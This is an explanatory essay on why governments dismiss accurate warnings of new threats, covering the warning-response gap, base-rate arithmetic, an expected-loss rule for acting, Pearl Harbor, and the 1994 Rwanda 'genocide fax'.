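# Why governments dismiss accurate warnings about new threats

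## What it means for a government to dismiss an accurate warning

Governments employ many people to warn them of dangers, including intelligence analysts, diplomats, epidemiologists, bank supervisors and flood engineers. Scientists and campaigners outside government also warn them without being asked. When a disaster happens anyway, an inquiry usually follows, and it often finds that someone had described the danger beforehand.

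Richard Clarke, a former White House head of counter-terrorism, had himself pressed for action against al-Qaeda before September 2001. One of his examples in the Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* is Ivor van Heerden, who became deputy director of Louisiana State University's hurricane centre in 1998 and began to model storm surges around New Orleans. He concluded that the city's levees could not withstand a hurricane as strong as Katrina, which arrived in August 2005. PeaceLab's *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020) records that critics accused leaders in the United States and Britain of recklessly ignoring warnings about Covid-19, and that the pandemic was called the worst intelligence failure in American history.

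Scholars use the term "warning-response gap" for people's failure to take preventive action after receiving a warning. Much of the writing on it comes from intelligence officers. According to *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024), a study by an analyst on the US Joint Staff, they began to treat warning as a separate discipline after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis, 2002) describes many post-mortems over the CIA's first fifty years, in growing numbers from the 1990s on.

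Post-mortems are limited, though, because people hold them after failures. When a government heeds a warning and prevents the harm, nothing happens, and Cynthia Grabo, who spent her career on warning in US intelligence, remarks in *Warning Intelligence* that a non-event attracts no attention. So the inquiries supply a long list of neglected warnings, but no matching list of warnings that worked or of warnings that deserved neglect.

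### When a warning counts as accurate

A warning is a communicated judgement that a harm is coming, meant to make someone act. This definition excludes some things that people later describe as warnings. A hydrologist who publishes a worrying graph in a journal has made a finding, which becomes a warning when she takes it to someone who could act on it. Meyer (2016), in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*, mentions the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, for which early warnings were supposedly plentiful. On closer examination, some of them lacked detail or credibility, and others did not meet the basic criteria for a warning.

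A new threat is a danger with no close precedent in the experience of the people being warned. A tsunami, for example, is familiar to a seismologist but may be new to the minister she is briefing.

Accuracy is the hardest of these terms to define because a warning makes several claims at once: who or what poses the threat, what form the harm will take, where and when it will happen, how likely it is and how bad it will be. Some of these can be right while others are wrong. Meyer notes that in 2009 the World Health Organization correctly judged how far swine flu would probably spread, but did not recognise and announce early enough that the virus was no more lethal than ordinary flu, and many countries over-reacted as a result.

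Dates cause the most trouble. As Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020) point out in *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, experts had known for years that Tunisia and Egypt were at risk of upheaval, but no one could have forecast that one man's self-immolation on 17 December 2010 would set off uprisings across the region. The experts had given strategic warning, meaning notice that a kind of crisis is likely, but could not give tactical warning, which specifies its time, place or method. How much an error in the date matters depends on the response. A warning that a levee will fail "within five years" is useful to an engineer who needs three years to rebuild it, but nearly useless to a mayor deciding whether to evacuate tonight.

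An analyst can also be right for the wrong reason. The analyst may overestimate one risk and underestimate another so that the errors cancel out, or the predicted event may happen by chance in a way the analyst never considered. Vague language makes accuracy harder to judge, since a forecaster who wrote that "serious instability cannot be ruled out" can claim credit for almost anything. If a forecaster puts the chance of a war at one in three, whether war breaks out does not show that the forecast was right or wrong, so only a long run of such forecasts can be scored.

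The long run also matters because some forecasts come true by chance. Ralph Gonzalez, a reader of Clarke's essay, observed that he could set up a blog for every major city and forecast an extreme economic downturn in each. If there were 500 such cities and one in a hundred had a severe slump in a given year, five of the blogs would be right, and a journalist who found one of them afterwards could wrongly conclude that its author had foreseen the slump.

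The term *accurate warning* is best kept for one that came before the harm, was specific enough to have been wrong, and proved true on the points a response would have depended on. Whether the recipient had good reason to believe it is a separate question, which depends on the evidence the warner offered and how often the same source, or similar sources, had been wrong. A government can therefore reject an accurate warning for sound reasons. Nobody can know at the time whether a rejected warning was accurate, because a warning is, in Grabo's words as quoted by Proctor, a hypothesis "whose validity can be neither confirmed nor refuted until it is too late".

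### The stages a warning passes through

Before a warning can prevent anything, officials have to collect the evidence, recognise what it means, pass that judgement upward, believe it, decide on a response and carry it out. Meyer instead divides the process into collection, forecasting, prioritisation, mobilisation and implementation. Proctor cites a CIA study that compares the process to a fragile chain, in which a break at any link makes the warning fail. If a warning has a 90% chance of getting through each of six stages, and the stages are independent, it has only about a 53% chance of getting through all of them.

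The same disaster can come about in very different ways, as an invented example shows. A mountain country has several hundred glacial lakes, none of which has ever burst. In two summers, one of them will break through the loose rock that holds it back and flood a town.

| Stage | How the lake warning fails there |
|---|---|
| Collect | The geological survey cancels the flights that photograph the lakes, so nobody sees the water rising. |
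| Recognise | The photographs arrive, and a technician files the change as ordinary summer melt. |
| Send upward | A geologist writes a memo saying that a flood is likely. Her director changes "likely" to "possible" and prints it on page 30 of the annual review. |
| Believe | The minister reads the memo, asks whether a lake has ever burst, hears that none has, and puts it aside. |
| Decide | The minister believes the memo, but draining the lake would cost a year's road budget, and he postpones it until after the election. |
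| Carry out | The cabinet orders the drainage, and two agencies spend the autumn arguing over who owns the pumps. |

In the last four versions, the archive contains a memo that names the right lake, and after the flood the newspapers will report that the government dismissed it. Only in the fourth version did anyone dismiss it in the ordinary sense of the word. Meyer, De Franco and Otto, who study warnings of violent conflict abroad, similarly distinguish between warnings that officials ignore, those they disbelieve and those they do not act on.

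A cruder division is in wider use. A casebook edited by Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School sorts failures into two types, as Proctor (2025) explains in a review, *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*. In a Type A failure, the intelligence service either does not detect the threat or does not communicate a warning of it. In a Type B failure, the service detects the threat and warns of it, but policymakers do not act. The first three rows of the table are Type A, and the fourth and fifth are Type B. The sixth fits neither type neatly, since the cabinet did act but its officials let it down. Proctor notes that the type of failure is hard to discern or open to debate in several of the book's cases.

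The types are hardest to tell apart in the middle of the chain. Henry Kissinger, as US national security adviser, reputedly told an intelligence officer, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." On Grønning and Stenslie's scheme this is a Type B failure, because the service gave the warning and has only a limited duty to persuade. Others hold that persuasion is part of the service's job, so an unconvincing warning is a bad one. Richard Betts goes further in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), arguing that intelligence failure is inseparable from policy failure because analysis and decision continually feed into each other and leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them.

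Definitions of a successful warning also differ. Grabo thought a warning was useless unless someone acted on it to prevent disaster. Proctor reports that the Pentagon's Defense Warning Network requires only that a warning enable a decision, which can be a decision to do nothing. The second standard is fairer to ministers. Ikani and colleagues accept that politicians may rank a well-founded threat below other problems, and that a leader with direct knowledge of a region may occasionally judge better than the analysts. They blame only leaders who disbelieve high-quality intelligence because they are too lazy to engage with it, don't want to admit an earlier failure, or wish it were untrue.

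Novelty makes every stage harder. Agencies collect information through the channels they already have. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, said that the agency missed the Arab uprisings because it relied on a handful of the region's leaders to explain the public mood. People struggle to recognize a new danger because they extend present trends in a straight line and because, as Meyer puts it, nobody has been able to test the available theories on a danger of that kind. A new danger often belongs to no particular office, so an analyst who spots it may not know where to report it. Recipients find the warning harder to believe because they have no earlier case to compare it with, and Clarke lists "That's never happened" among the most common grounds for ignoring an expert. Those who do believe the warning then have no plan, budget line or trained staff ready to deal with the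 danger.

The last of these handicaps is the least certain. Ikani and colleagues note that a government can be completely surprised and still cope well, because soldiers and emergency services are useful in many kinds of crisis. A government can also prepare before it receives a specific warning. In one of the casebook's chapters, Norwegian officials had strategic warning that hostile states might gain access to sensitive technology by buying companies, and the government created a legal framework. When tactical warnings came about a Russia-connected buyer for a company called Bergen, the government had the power to intervene.

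### How warnings reach a US president

Many of the best-documented cases are American, and three channels recur in them. One is the President's Daily Brief, a classified intelligence summary that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence assembles from the agencies' work. Briefers take it to the president and a small number of senior officials. It quickly puts a warning in front of the one person who can direct the whole government to act, but the warning competes for attention with everything else in that day's issue, and the analysts who write it do not recommend policy.

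A National Intelligence Estimate is slower and more formal. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts, drafts it, and the agencies negotiate an agreed judgement and record their dissents. This often takes months, though the council can work faster in a crisis. A president can learn from an estimate what the intelligence agencies as a whole think and how sure they are. Its wording needs care because readers interpret words differently. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, decision-makers took a "fair chance" of success to mean that success was likely, but the phrase was meant to convey odds of about one in three.

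A warning can become policy in the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level committee of the National Security Council. The secretaries of state and defence and other department heads meet there, normally without the president, to settle what they can and prepare the rest for his decision. A danger that nobody puts on the committee's agenda may appear regularly in the daily brief for months without any department being held responsible for dealing with it.

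Ikani and colleagues describe the result as a bottleneck, in which a few senior people receive a massive number of assessments. This concentration of authority also lets the system move fast once the president takes a warning seriously. The National Intelligence Council once had an officer whose only task was warning. Proctor lists the post as a former one, and the scholars John Gentry and Joseph Gordon have criticised the model that replaced it, in which every analyst is supposed to be a warning analyst. Many warnings also go to bodies outside this system. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, a warning about mortgage lending would naturally have gone to the Federal Reserve and the bank regulators.

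### Four explanations

Researchers and former officials have offered four main explanations of why accurate warnings fail:

- True warnings cannot be told from false ones in advance, because before the event both rest on the same kind of incomplete and ambiguous evidence.
- Leaders receive the warning, and may well accept it, but do not act, because action is costly, its benefits are uncertain, or the warning is too general to suggest what to do.
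- Organisations discard or reinterpret information that contradicts what they already believe and how they already work.
- Ignored warners have recognisable traits in common, so that a government could pick them out with a checklist such as the "Cassandra coefficient" of Clarke and his co-author R. P. Eddy.

More than one of these explanations may be true of the same disaster, but they differ on four questions about any case. One is whether anyone could have recognised the warning as correct when it arrived. The first explanation holds only if nobody could have, and the fourth only if somebody could. Another is whether the people who received the warning believed it. If they did, the third explanation becomes much weaker and the second becomes stronger. A third is whether they had a usable response whose burdens they might reasonably have accepted. Without one, believing the warning would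 have changed little. The last is how many similar warnings from similar sources were wrong, which the record of a single disaster cannot show.

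## The view that accurate warnings cannot be told from noise in advance

An inquiry can pick out the accurate warning because it knows what happened, but the officials received that warning among many others, most of which pointed to something else or to nothing. Supporters of this view think that difficulty accounts for most neglected warnings. They say the officials may have been honest, attentive and clever and still had no way to know which memo to believe.

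The classic statement of this view is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), a study of the Japanese attack. Wohlstetter distinguished signals, the clues that point to what an adversary intends, from noise, the many clues that are irrelevant or misleading.

### What Washington and Hawaii knew in 1941

On 7 December 1941, aircraft from Japanese carriers attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii. The attack killed 2,403 Americans and sank or damaged eight battleships, while Japan lost 29 aircraft and a few submarines. These figures come from the Department of Defense's *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (1995), a review of whether the government had treated Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, and Walter Short, who commanded the Army forces responsible for protecting it, too harshly.

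The government had plenty of information. Army and Navy codebreakers were reading Japan's main diplomatic cipher and called the product MAGIC. Radio analysts located Japanese warships from their call signs and the direction of their transmissions. The embassy in Tokyo sent good political reports, and American newspaper correspondents there predicted events accurately. *The Intractability of Strategic Surprise* (Institute for National Strategic Studies, 1996) recounts that Wohlstetter, after reviewing this evidence, concluded that the United States had never had so complete an intelligence picture of an enemy. The picture lacked only the date, a list of targets and a sound estimate of how desperate and daring the Japanese were.

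American officials had also considered an attack on Pearl Harbor possible. In January 1941 the Secretary of the Navy ranked bombing from the air as the most probable danger to the base. In March two senior air officers in Hawaii wrote that a fast raiding force might arrive with no warning from intelligence. The Army's board of inquiry, in *Critical Period*, found that the best military minds in Hawaii had judged an all-out air attack to be the danger to prepare for. Kimmel and Short therefore had strategic warning, in the sense used earlier.

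The clues became more frequent in the last ten days before the attack. Most of the clues below appear in the Central Intelligence Group's *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), which condensed the findings of a joint congressional committee.

| Clue | What it looks like now | How people could read it then |
|---|---|---|
| On 27 November the Navy Department sent Kimmel a "war warning". | War was days away. | The message named the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula north of Malaya and Borneo as likely targets. |
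| Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report on the ships in harbour at least twice a week. | Japan was choosing its targets. | Japan was also investigating naval bases at Seattle, San Diego, Panama and Manila. |
| Japanese consulates received orders to destroy their codes. | War was certain. | War was certain somewhere. |
| American listeners lost track of the Japanese carriers. | The carriers were crossing the Pacific in radio silence. | The carriers were in port, where ships use the radio less. |
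| On 6 December the FBI handed over a telephone call in which someone in Japan asked about aircraft, searchlights and ships in Hawaii. | An attacker was making last checks. | Short thought it was nothing to get excited about. |
| Radar picked up aircraft more than 130 miles from Oahu on the morning of 7 December. | The attack had begun. | American bombers were due from California that morning. |

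An officer who took each clue by itself could reasonably read it as innocent. Other evidence misled him further. Many officials expected Japan to attack Siberia, the commanders in Hawaii worried more about sabotage than bombs, and the Japanese planted deceptive signals for American listeners.

Wohlstetter thought that a series of alerts that came to nothing had also numbed officers to later ones. Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened* records that the War and Navy Departments told both commanders on 16 October that Japan might attack the United States and Britain, and another warning followed on 24 November.

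Her most striking case comes from the Philippines. American commanders in Manila learned of the attack on Pearl Harbor nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft reached them, but were still unprepared. The commanders knew that Japan's six large carriers were at Hawaii, and intelligence officers had wrongly told them that the Zero fighter could not fly to the Philippines from Formosa. So even after learning that war had started, they did not know that they would be attacked next.

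Thomas Schelling, an economist and strategist, wrote the book's foreword, and the business blog SKMurphy (2018) reprints long passages of it. Schelling denied that the government had been asleep. He wrote that officials were expecting a Japanese attack but were so busy with the obvious ones that they "neglected to hedge" against the one that came. He called the danger "a poverty of expectations", meaning a habit of attending to a few familiar threats whether or not they are the likely ones. He thought planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. People assume that a possibility nobody has studied is unlikely because it looks strange, and so nobody studies it, a problem that matters most for new threats.

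### Why Betts thought failures inevitable

Wohlstetter had written about a single attack, but Richard Betts extended her conclusion to intelligence work in general in *Analysis, War, and Decision*. He argued that reorganising the agencies cannot prevent failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, the people who judge it are ambivalent, and the reforms that follow one failure decay before the next. He thought many sources of error are dilemmas, in which correcting one error makes another more likely.

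Two failures he cites illustrate this. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria surprised Israel, largely because analysts disregarded warning signs that contradicted their finished assessments that war was unlikely. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision-makers made the opposite mistake and followed the latest raw reports over the refined analysis. A rule of trusting the finished analysis would have helped in 1974 but made things worse in 1973.

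Betts also noted that the United States already had versions of three reforms proposed in Israel after the 1973 war: an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and a central unit to evaluate evidence. But American intelligence was as surprised by the 1973 attack as the Israelis were, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies.

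The other usual remedies have similar drawbacks. If analysts always report the worst that could happen, they will miss few attacks but send so many warnings that leaders stop listening. A government that does respond to every warning may frighten an adversary into striking first. Merging agencies closes the gaps between them but also removes the rival office that might have caught a mistake. Another proposal is "multiple advocacy", in which officials with opposing views argue in front of the leader. Betts thought that, with poor data and little time, this would strengthen wrong arguments as well as right ones, since a leader who is not an expert struggles to judge between experts. Leaders also have little time for reading. Betts recalled that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff he never managed to read all the intelligence relevant to his work.

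An accurate warning can also appear wrong because the government mobilises in response and the enemy calls off the attack. Something like this may have happened in Israel in 1973. The Israeli command rated an attack more probable in May than in October, but none came in May. Historians now think the Arab states may have changed their minds at the last moment. According to the scholar Michael Handel, in a personal communication cited by Betts, the Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility over the May alarm and could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right.

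Betts makes a strong case that surprise is inevitable, in the sense that a government will sometimes be surprised whatever it does. But some arrangements may still lead to fewer surprises than others, and any particular surprise may have been avoidable. Wohlstetter herself wrote that the uncertainties might be reduced, though probably not eliminated. Betts also blamed most major failures more on the psychology of leaders than on analysts' failure to find the relevant facts, and a leader's unwillingness to believe good evidence is a different problem from noise.

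### The arithmetic of rare threats

Betts repeats a story about a retired researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. The man reputedly said that worriers came to him every year predicting war, that he denied it each time, and that he was "only wrong twice." He was right in 45 of 47 years, but his forecasts would have been no help in 1914 or 1939.

His record looks good because major wars are rare. An event's base rate is how often it happens in comparable cases, and when the base rate is low, most alarms will be false even if the warner is good. Engineers worked out this logic in the 1950s while trying to decide whether a faint trace on a receiver was a real signal. It applies to any warner who can make both false alarms, which are warnings of something that does not happen, and misses, which are harms that come without a warning.

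Suppose that a threat is real in 1% of the cases a warner examines. The warner catches 90% of the real threats, and raises a false alarm in 5% of the cases where there is no threat. Over 10,000 cases the results look like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat is real | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Threat is not real | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The warner raises 585 alarms, and 90 of them are true. The chance that any one alarm is true is therefore 90 ÷ 585, or about 15%. The same answer comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a threat once an alarm has sounded:

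(0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

This warner is better than most real ones, and the alarm raises the chance of a threat fifteenfold, from 1% to 15%. Even so, an official who ignored every alarm would be right about 85% of the time. An inquiry, however, would study only the 100 disasters and find that a clear warning had come before 90 of them.

The warner could set a stricter standard of proof. If she then caught only 60% of real threats but cut her false alarms to 1% of the other cases, about 38% of her alarms would be true, and 40 in every 100 disasters would come with no warning. If she instead lowered her standard, so that she caught 99% of real threats but raised false alarms in 20% of the other cases, fewer than 5% of her alarms would be true. Changing the standard reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other, so she needs better evidence or better judgement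 to reduce both. This illustrates Betts's point about reform, because an agency disgraced by a miss will usually lower its standard of proof, and one disgraced by a false alarm will raise it.

The base rate matters as much as the warner's skill. If the threat were real in 10% of cases, two-thirds of the original warner's alarms would be true. But for a new threat nobody knows the base rate, because there are no comparable cases to count. Two officials who agree about how good the warner is can therefore reasonably disagree about her alarm, since one who assumes a base rate of 1% will think it is probably false and one who assumes 10% will think it is probably true.

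### When to act on a warning that is probably false

An official does not have to believe a warning to have reason to act on it. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *D* the damage it would do, *L* the part of that damage that a response would avert, and *C* the cost of the response, which the government pays whether or not the threat is real. If the government does nothing, its expected loss is *p* × *D*. If it responds, its expected loss is *C* + *p* × (*D* − *L*). The second figure is the smaller one whenever

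*p* × *L* > *C*

The government should act when the probability, *p*, is greater than the cost of acting, *C*, divided by the loss averted, *L*.

Suppose that a flood from the glacial lake would do 100 million dollars of damage to the town below, counting lives as well as buildings. The warner in the worked example raises an alarm, so *p* is about 0.15. Draining the lake would avert all the damage, but it would cost 20 million and the expected saving is only about 15 million, so it is not worth doing. Installing sirens and marking routes to high ground would avert only 30 million of the damage, but it would cost 1 million and the expected saving is about 4.6 million, so the town should do that on the same evidence.

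With this warner, a response that costs more than about 15% of the loss it averts is not worth making even after an alarm. A response that costs less than about 0.1% is worth making even when she is silent, because she misses some threats. Her warnings can change the right decision only for responses between those two limits. An official who says "we couldn't have known" has therefore explained why he did not drain the lake, but he still has to explain why there were no sirens, which cost much less.

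*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) applies this kind of reasoning to the ten days before Pearl Harbor. It uses documents of the time to reconstruct what a Navy analyst in Washington might have believed on 27 November. An Army analysis that summer had named five places Japan might try to seize, and Hawaii was not one of them. The paper puts the chance that the Japanese carriers' next target was Manila Bay at about 86%, and Oahu at about 10%. The analyst then revises these figures twice a day as the carriers stay silent on the radio, which is a clue because a force on its way to a surprise attack would hide. Even on 6 December, the analyst would have put the chance of an attack on Oahu within a week at only 2.5%.

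Blum and Paté-Cornell's model nevertheless produces an alert for Oahu on 2 December, because they set the cost of an alert at one hundred-thousandth of the loss from a successful surprise attack. They concede that no document records how the chiefs of the Army and Navy weighed these costs, and that they based the figures on their own sense of history. At that ratio the model produces an alert at almost any probability of attack, so the alert is weak evidence about what the chiefs should have concluded. The probabilities are more useful. Blum and Paté-Cornell suggest that on 5 December there was perhaps a 0.5% chance of an attack on the fleet in harbour within four days. On that figure, sending the fleet to sea made sense if the lost training and other costs came to less than 0.5% of the damage it would have averted in an attack.

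Simpler precautions were also available. The Department of Defense review found that the Army kept the ammunition for its anti-aircraft guns some distance from the batteries and its fighters on four hours' notice, and that only four Army fighters managed to take off. Kimmel did not have enough aircraft to search the whole circle around Hawaii for long, but he had cruisers and destroyers that could have served as lookouts. The review concluded that other choices might not have prevented the attack but could have reduced the damage. None of these steps required knowing that the attack was coming on 7 December, or that it was coming to Hawaii at all. Wohlstetter similarly advised at the end of her book that governments have to accept uncertainty and make plans that work without the certainty that codebreaking seems to promise.

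The rule is harder to apply when precautions conflict. Short had his aircraft parked close together so that guards could protect them from saboteurs, which made them easier to bomb. The cost of a response also has to include any loss of trust, if people who evacuate needlessly are slower to leave the next time. And the rule gives little guidance when *p* is a guess. Even at a probability of one in a million, a large enough disaster can make almost any response look worthwhile, and a hundred people could each warn of a different one. Without some evidence about *p*, the government will end up paying for precautions against whichever threat sounds worst.

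### Whether the receivers made the noise

Critics can object that whether a clue counts as signal or noise depends on what the person receiving it expects, and that American expectations in 1941 were partly prejudice. In *Pearl Harbor*, an article for a CIA journal, A. R. Northridge blames a false picture of the Japanese. Americans widely believed that Japanese people could copy but not invent, that their factories could make nothing durable, and that they saw too poorly to fly or bomb well. But foreign military observers in China had admired the skill of Japan's troops and the power of its army air force. Northridge, who had lived in China under Japanese rule, also recalls a university professor who told an audience on 5 December that Japan would probably attack that weekend and would raid Hawaii to keep the Americans from reinforcing the Philippines. The professor had no secret information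 and relied on the daily newspapers.

One correct forecast proves little, since one of 500 gloomy bloggers will be right about a slump by chance. The professor's reasoning is harder to dismiss, because he was right about the purpose of the raid as well as the place. The evidence about Japanese competence was also not secret. In the terms of the worked example, the receivers started from too low a base rate for a bold and skilful attack. They could have corrected it from reports they already had, along with their mistake about the range of the Zero and perhaps their belief that the silent carriers were in port.

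Wohlstetter had anticipated much of this objection. She wrote that it is hard to hear a signal when one is listening for the wrong one, and that beliefs about what is likely always direct people's attention. Blum and Paté-Cornell make the same point about their model, which can process new clues consistently but cannot show that the analyst's starting beliefs were wrong. Noise therefore remains part of the explanation, but its amount is not fixed, and an organisation can add to it by holding on to a comfortable belief. Northridge himself thought an analyst in 1941 had little chance of predicting the attack, but he blamed the stereotype more than the quantity of conflicting evidence.

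The other objection is that some signals never reached the people who needed them, so noise cannot explain why those people missed them. Washington told neither Kimmel nor Short that Tokyo had asked for regular reports on the ships at Pearl Harbor. The Army sent Short no MAGIC at all. Kimmel knew by 2 December that the carriers were missing and did not tell Short. A few messages, including one in which Tokyo asked about the fleet's defences, were not translated until after the attack because there were too few linguists.

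Joseph Rochefort, who led the Navy's codebreaking unit in Hawaii, thought historians had made too much of the withheld diplomatic decrypts. In an oral history quoted by Station HYPO (2018), he said that with them "all we could have done was to have warned Admiral Kimmel", who would still have followed instructions from Washington. The congressional committee agreed that missing information did not excuse the commanders, since it thought they already had enough to make a correct estimate. The Department of Defense review is more cautious. It found that the withheld intelligence might have led Kimmel and Short to suspect that Hawaii was a target, and that what they did have was enough to justify more vigilance. The review's standard is fairer because it does not require the commanders to have predicted the attack, and the committee itself admitted that the important clues seemed more significant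 in hindsight.

Washington was secretive because Japan would have changed its cipher if it had learned that Americans were reading it, and MAGIC would have ended. The Army also doubted that its own codes were secure enough to carry the decrypts to Hawaii. The committee accepted that the commanders could not have had all the material, but thought officials should have sent them the relevant parts as estimates, without the source. The Navy already did this occasionally for Kimmel.

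## The view that warnings are received but leaders do not act on them

In the Type B failures described earlier, a fairly clear warning reached people who had the power to respond, and they did nothing or far less than it called for. At Pearl Harbor, by contrast, some of the clues never reached the commanders who needed them, and the rest were hard to read. Scholars who start from Type B failures look for the cause more in leaders' decisions than in the evidence. They think leaders often hear a warning, and sometimes believe it, but find it easier to wait than to act.

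### Why leaders put off the choice

Alexander George, a political scientist, and Jane Holl, who directed the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict, gave this view its best-known form in a 1997 report for the commission, *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*. They argued that a leader who accepts a warning also has to accept a hard choice, and that leaders put off hard choices when they can. Better forecasting alone would therefore not be enough to prevent wars, although many people then hoped it would be. Korea in 1950 fits their description. In January, the American Secretary of State had described a Pacific defence line that excluded South Korea. Officials who took reports of a possible North Korean invasion seriously that spring would have had to reopen the question of whether to defend the country.

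The leaders also thought an ambiguous early warning was a poor reason for costly action. An early warning leaves time for cheap measures, such as mediation or a small force, but the evidence for it is thin. By the time the evidence is strong, those measures may no longer work.

Postponement can therefore be sensible. In the glacial lake example, the lake threatens 100 million dollars of damage and the alarm has a 15% chance of being true. Suppose that engineers find a cheaper way to drain the lake, for 12 million. Draining it now would prevent 15 million of damage on average, a net gain of 3 million. If the town waits a year, the engineers will know whether the danger is real. An emergency operation would then cost 30 million and prevent only 70 million of the damage, a net gain of 40 million, but the town would pay for it only if the danger were real. Waiting therefore gains 15% of 40 million,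 or 6 million, on average, which is better than acting now. If no emergency operation were possible, waiting would gain nothing and the town should drain the lake now. An official who postpones a decision should be able to explain what she could still do later.

George and Holl advised that a warning should come with options for responding. A minister who hears only that a country may collapse can do little, but one who also receives three possible responses, with their costs, can choose among them. However, an analyst who recommends a policy may start to look like an advocate for it, and readers may then discount the analysis.

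### Rwanda in 1994

Rwanda became the standard example of the problem. In April 1994 Hutu extremists began massacring the Tutsi minority, and in about 100 days they killed around 800,000 people, including Hutus who opposed them. A UN peacekeeping force had been in the country since October 1993 to help the government and the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mainly Tutsi rebel army, carry out the peace agreement they had signed that August in Arusha, Tanzania.

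In 1999, an independent inquiry for the United Nations reported that the peacekeeping mission in Rwanda had weaknesses from the start. The Arusha agreement had called for an international force to help find arms caches and recover illegal weapons. The Secretary-General proposed that the peacekeepers help recover arms, but the Security Council left this task out of the mandate. A week after the agreement was signed, the UN published a report by Waly Bacre Ndiaye, its investigator of unlawful executions, that described massacres of Tutsis and discussed whether they were genocide. Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who planned the force and then commanded it, did not know of this report, and told the inquiry that he would otherwise have reconsidered how many troops to recommend.

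On 10 January 1994 Dallaire's officers met an informant, Jean-Pierre Turatsinze, who described himself as a senior trainer in the Interahamwe, the ruling party's militia. Dallaire reported the meeting to New York that night in a cable dated 11 January. The informant said the militia had trained 1,700 men and placed them around Kigali, the capital, in groups of 40. He said it planned to provoke Belgian peacekeepers and kill some of them so that Belgium would withdraw its battalion. He also said he had orders to register every Tutsi in the city, suspected the purpose was extermination, and had men who could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes. He offered to show the peacekeepers a cache of at least 135 weapons if they would protect his family. Dallaire told headquarters that he intended to act within 36 hours and asked for guidance only on how to protect the informant. He added that he could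 not completely rule out a trap.

*The Rwanda "Genocide Fax"* (Dobbs, 2014) reconstructs UN headquarters' reply to Dallaire's fax from UN and tribunal documents. Headquarters ordered Dallaire that evening to take no action until it gave him clear guidance. The next day Iqbal Riza, an assistant to peacekeeping chief Kofi Annan, drafted a fuller answer. He wrote that a raid went beyond the mandate and told Dallaire to avoid anything that might lead to the use of force and "unanticipated repercussions". He instructed Dallaire to inform President Juvénal Habyarimana, whose party ran the militia, and demand that he restrain the extremists. Headquarters also refused to protect the informant. The deaths of American soldiers in Somalia the previous autumn had made both the UN and Washington wary of using force.

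The evidence grew stronger over the next few days. On 12 January the informant showed a peacekeeper about 50 automatic rifles at the ruling party's headquarters, and the next evening he led officers to three other sites, one of which held more than 100. On 31 January Dallaire sent New York a long memorandum arguing that the Arusha agreement allowed his troops to recover such weapons. Headquarters replied on 3 February that the troops should only monitor.

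Dallaire's cable met George and Holl's condition because it included an option. Headquarters rejected the option and, with it, the warning. Riza had reasons for caution. Only the 420 or so Belgians among Dallaire's 2,548 troops had adequate equipment and preparation, and a failed raid might have led to deaths and ended the mission. It is also unclear how much of the killing a successful raid would have prevented, because the killers mostly used machetes and other simple weapons. Seizing the rifles might still have shown the extremists that the UN would resist them, which was part of Dallaire's purpose.

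The other refusals are harder to defend. The informant said he had lists of Tutsis marked for death, but when the peacekeepers asked to see them, he asked where his security was. Protecting his family would have required far less than a raid and might have produced the best available evidence of the militia's intentions. Headquarters also did not take up a proposal by Dallaire and his civilian superior, Jacques-Roger Booh-Booh, for a UN radio station in Rwanda.

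### Warning as persuasion

Christoph Meyer, a political scientist, doubted the usual account of Rwanda, according to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019). He wondered whether governments could have completely ignored warnings that were so plentiful, early and good. In *Recasting the Warning-Response Problem* (2010), Meyer, Florian Otto, John Brante and Chiara De Franco argued that scholars had concentrated on improving predictions and neglected what happens after they are made. They treated a warning as an attempt to persuade, and asked when policymakers notice, accept, prioritize and respond to it.

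After Dallaire's cable, different recipients stopped at different steps. The first row below comes from the UN inquiry and the rest from Dobbs.

| Recipient | How far the warning got |
|---|---|
| The Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali | He did not notice it. His office had a copy on file, but he said that nobody showed it to him until later. |
| Belgian military intelligence | Its Rwanda analyst read the informant's reports and did not believe them, because the man was a deserter who might want money or asylum. |
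| The French embassy in Kigali | Diplomats called the information "serious" and "plausible", but suspected a manoeuvre to discredit the president. |
| The UN peacekeeping department | Officials took it seriously enough to have Dallaire confront the president, but refused the raid. |
| The United States | UN officials briefed American diplomats on the growing crisis. The administration did not want to run any significant risk in Rwanda. |

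In *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (2019), a chapter of their book *Warning about War*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto write that a warning may contain a knowledge claim about what will happen, a relevance claim about why the recipient should care, and an action claim about what to do. Whether these claims persuade depends on the source's credibility, the wording of the message, the recipient's agenda, and the relationship between source and recipient. Diplomats and intelligence analysts warn from inside the system, while journalists and aid organisations warn from outside and may have to win public attention. The chapter treats success as a matter of degree, so a warning that makes a minister pay attention or change her mind has had some effect even if she fails to prevent the war.

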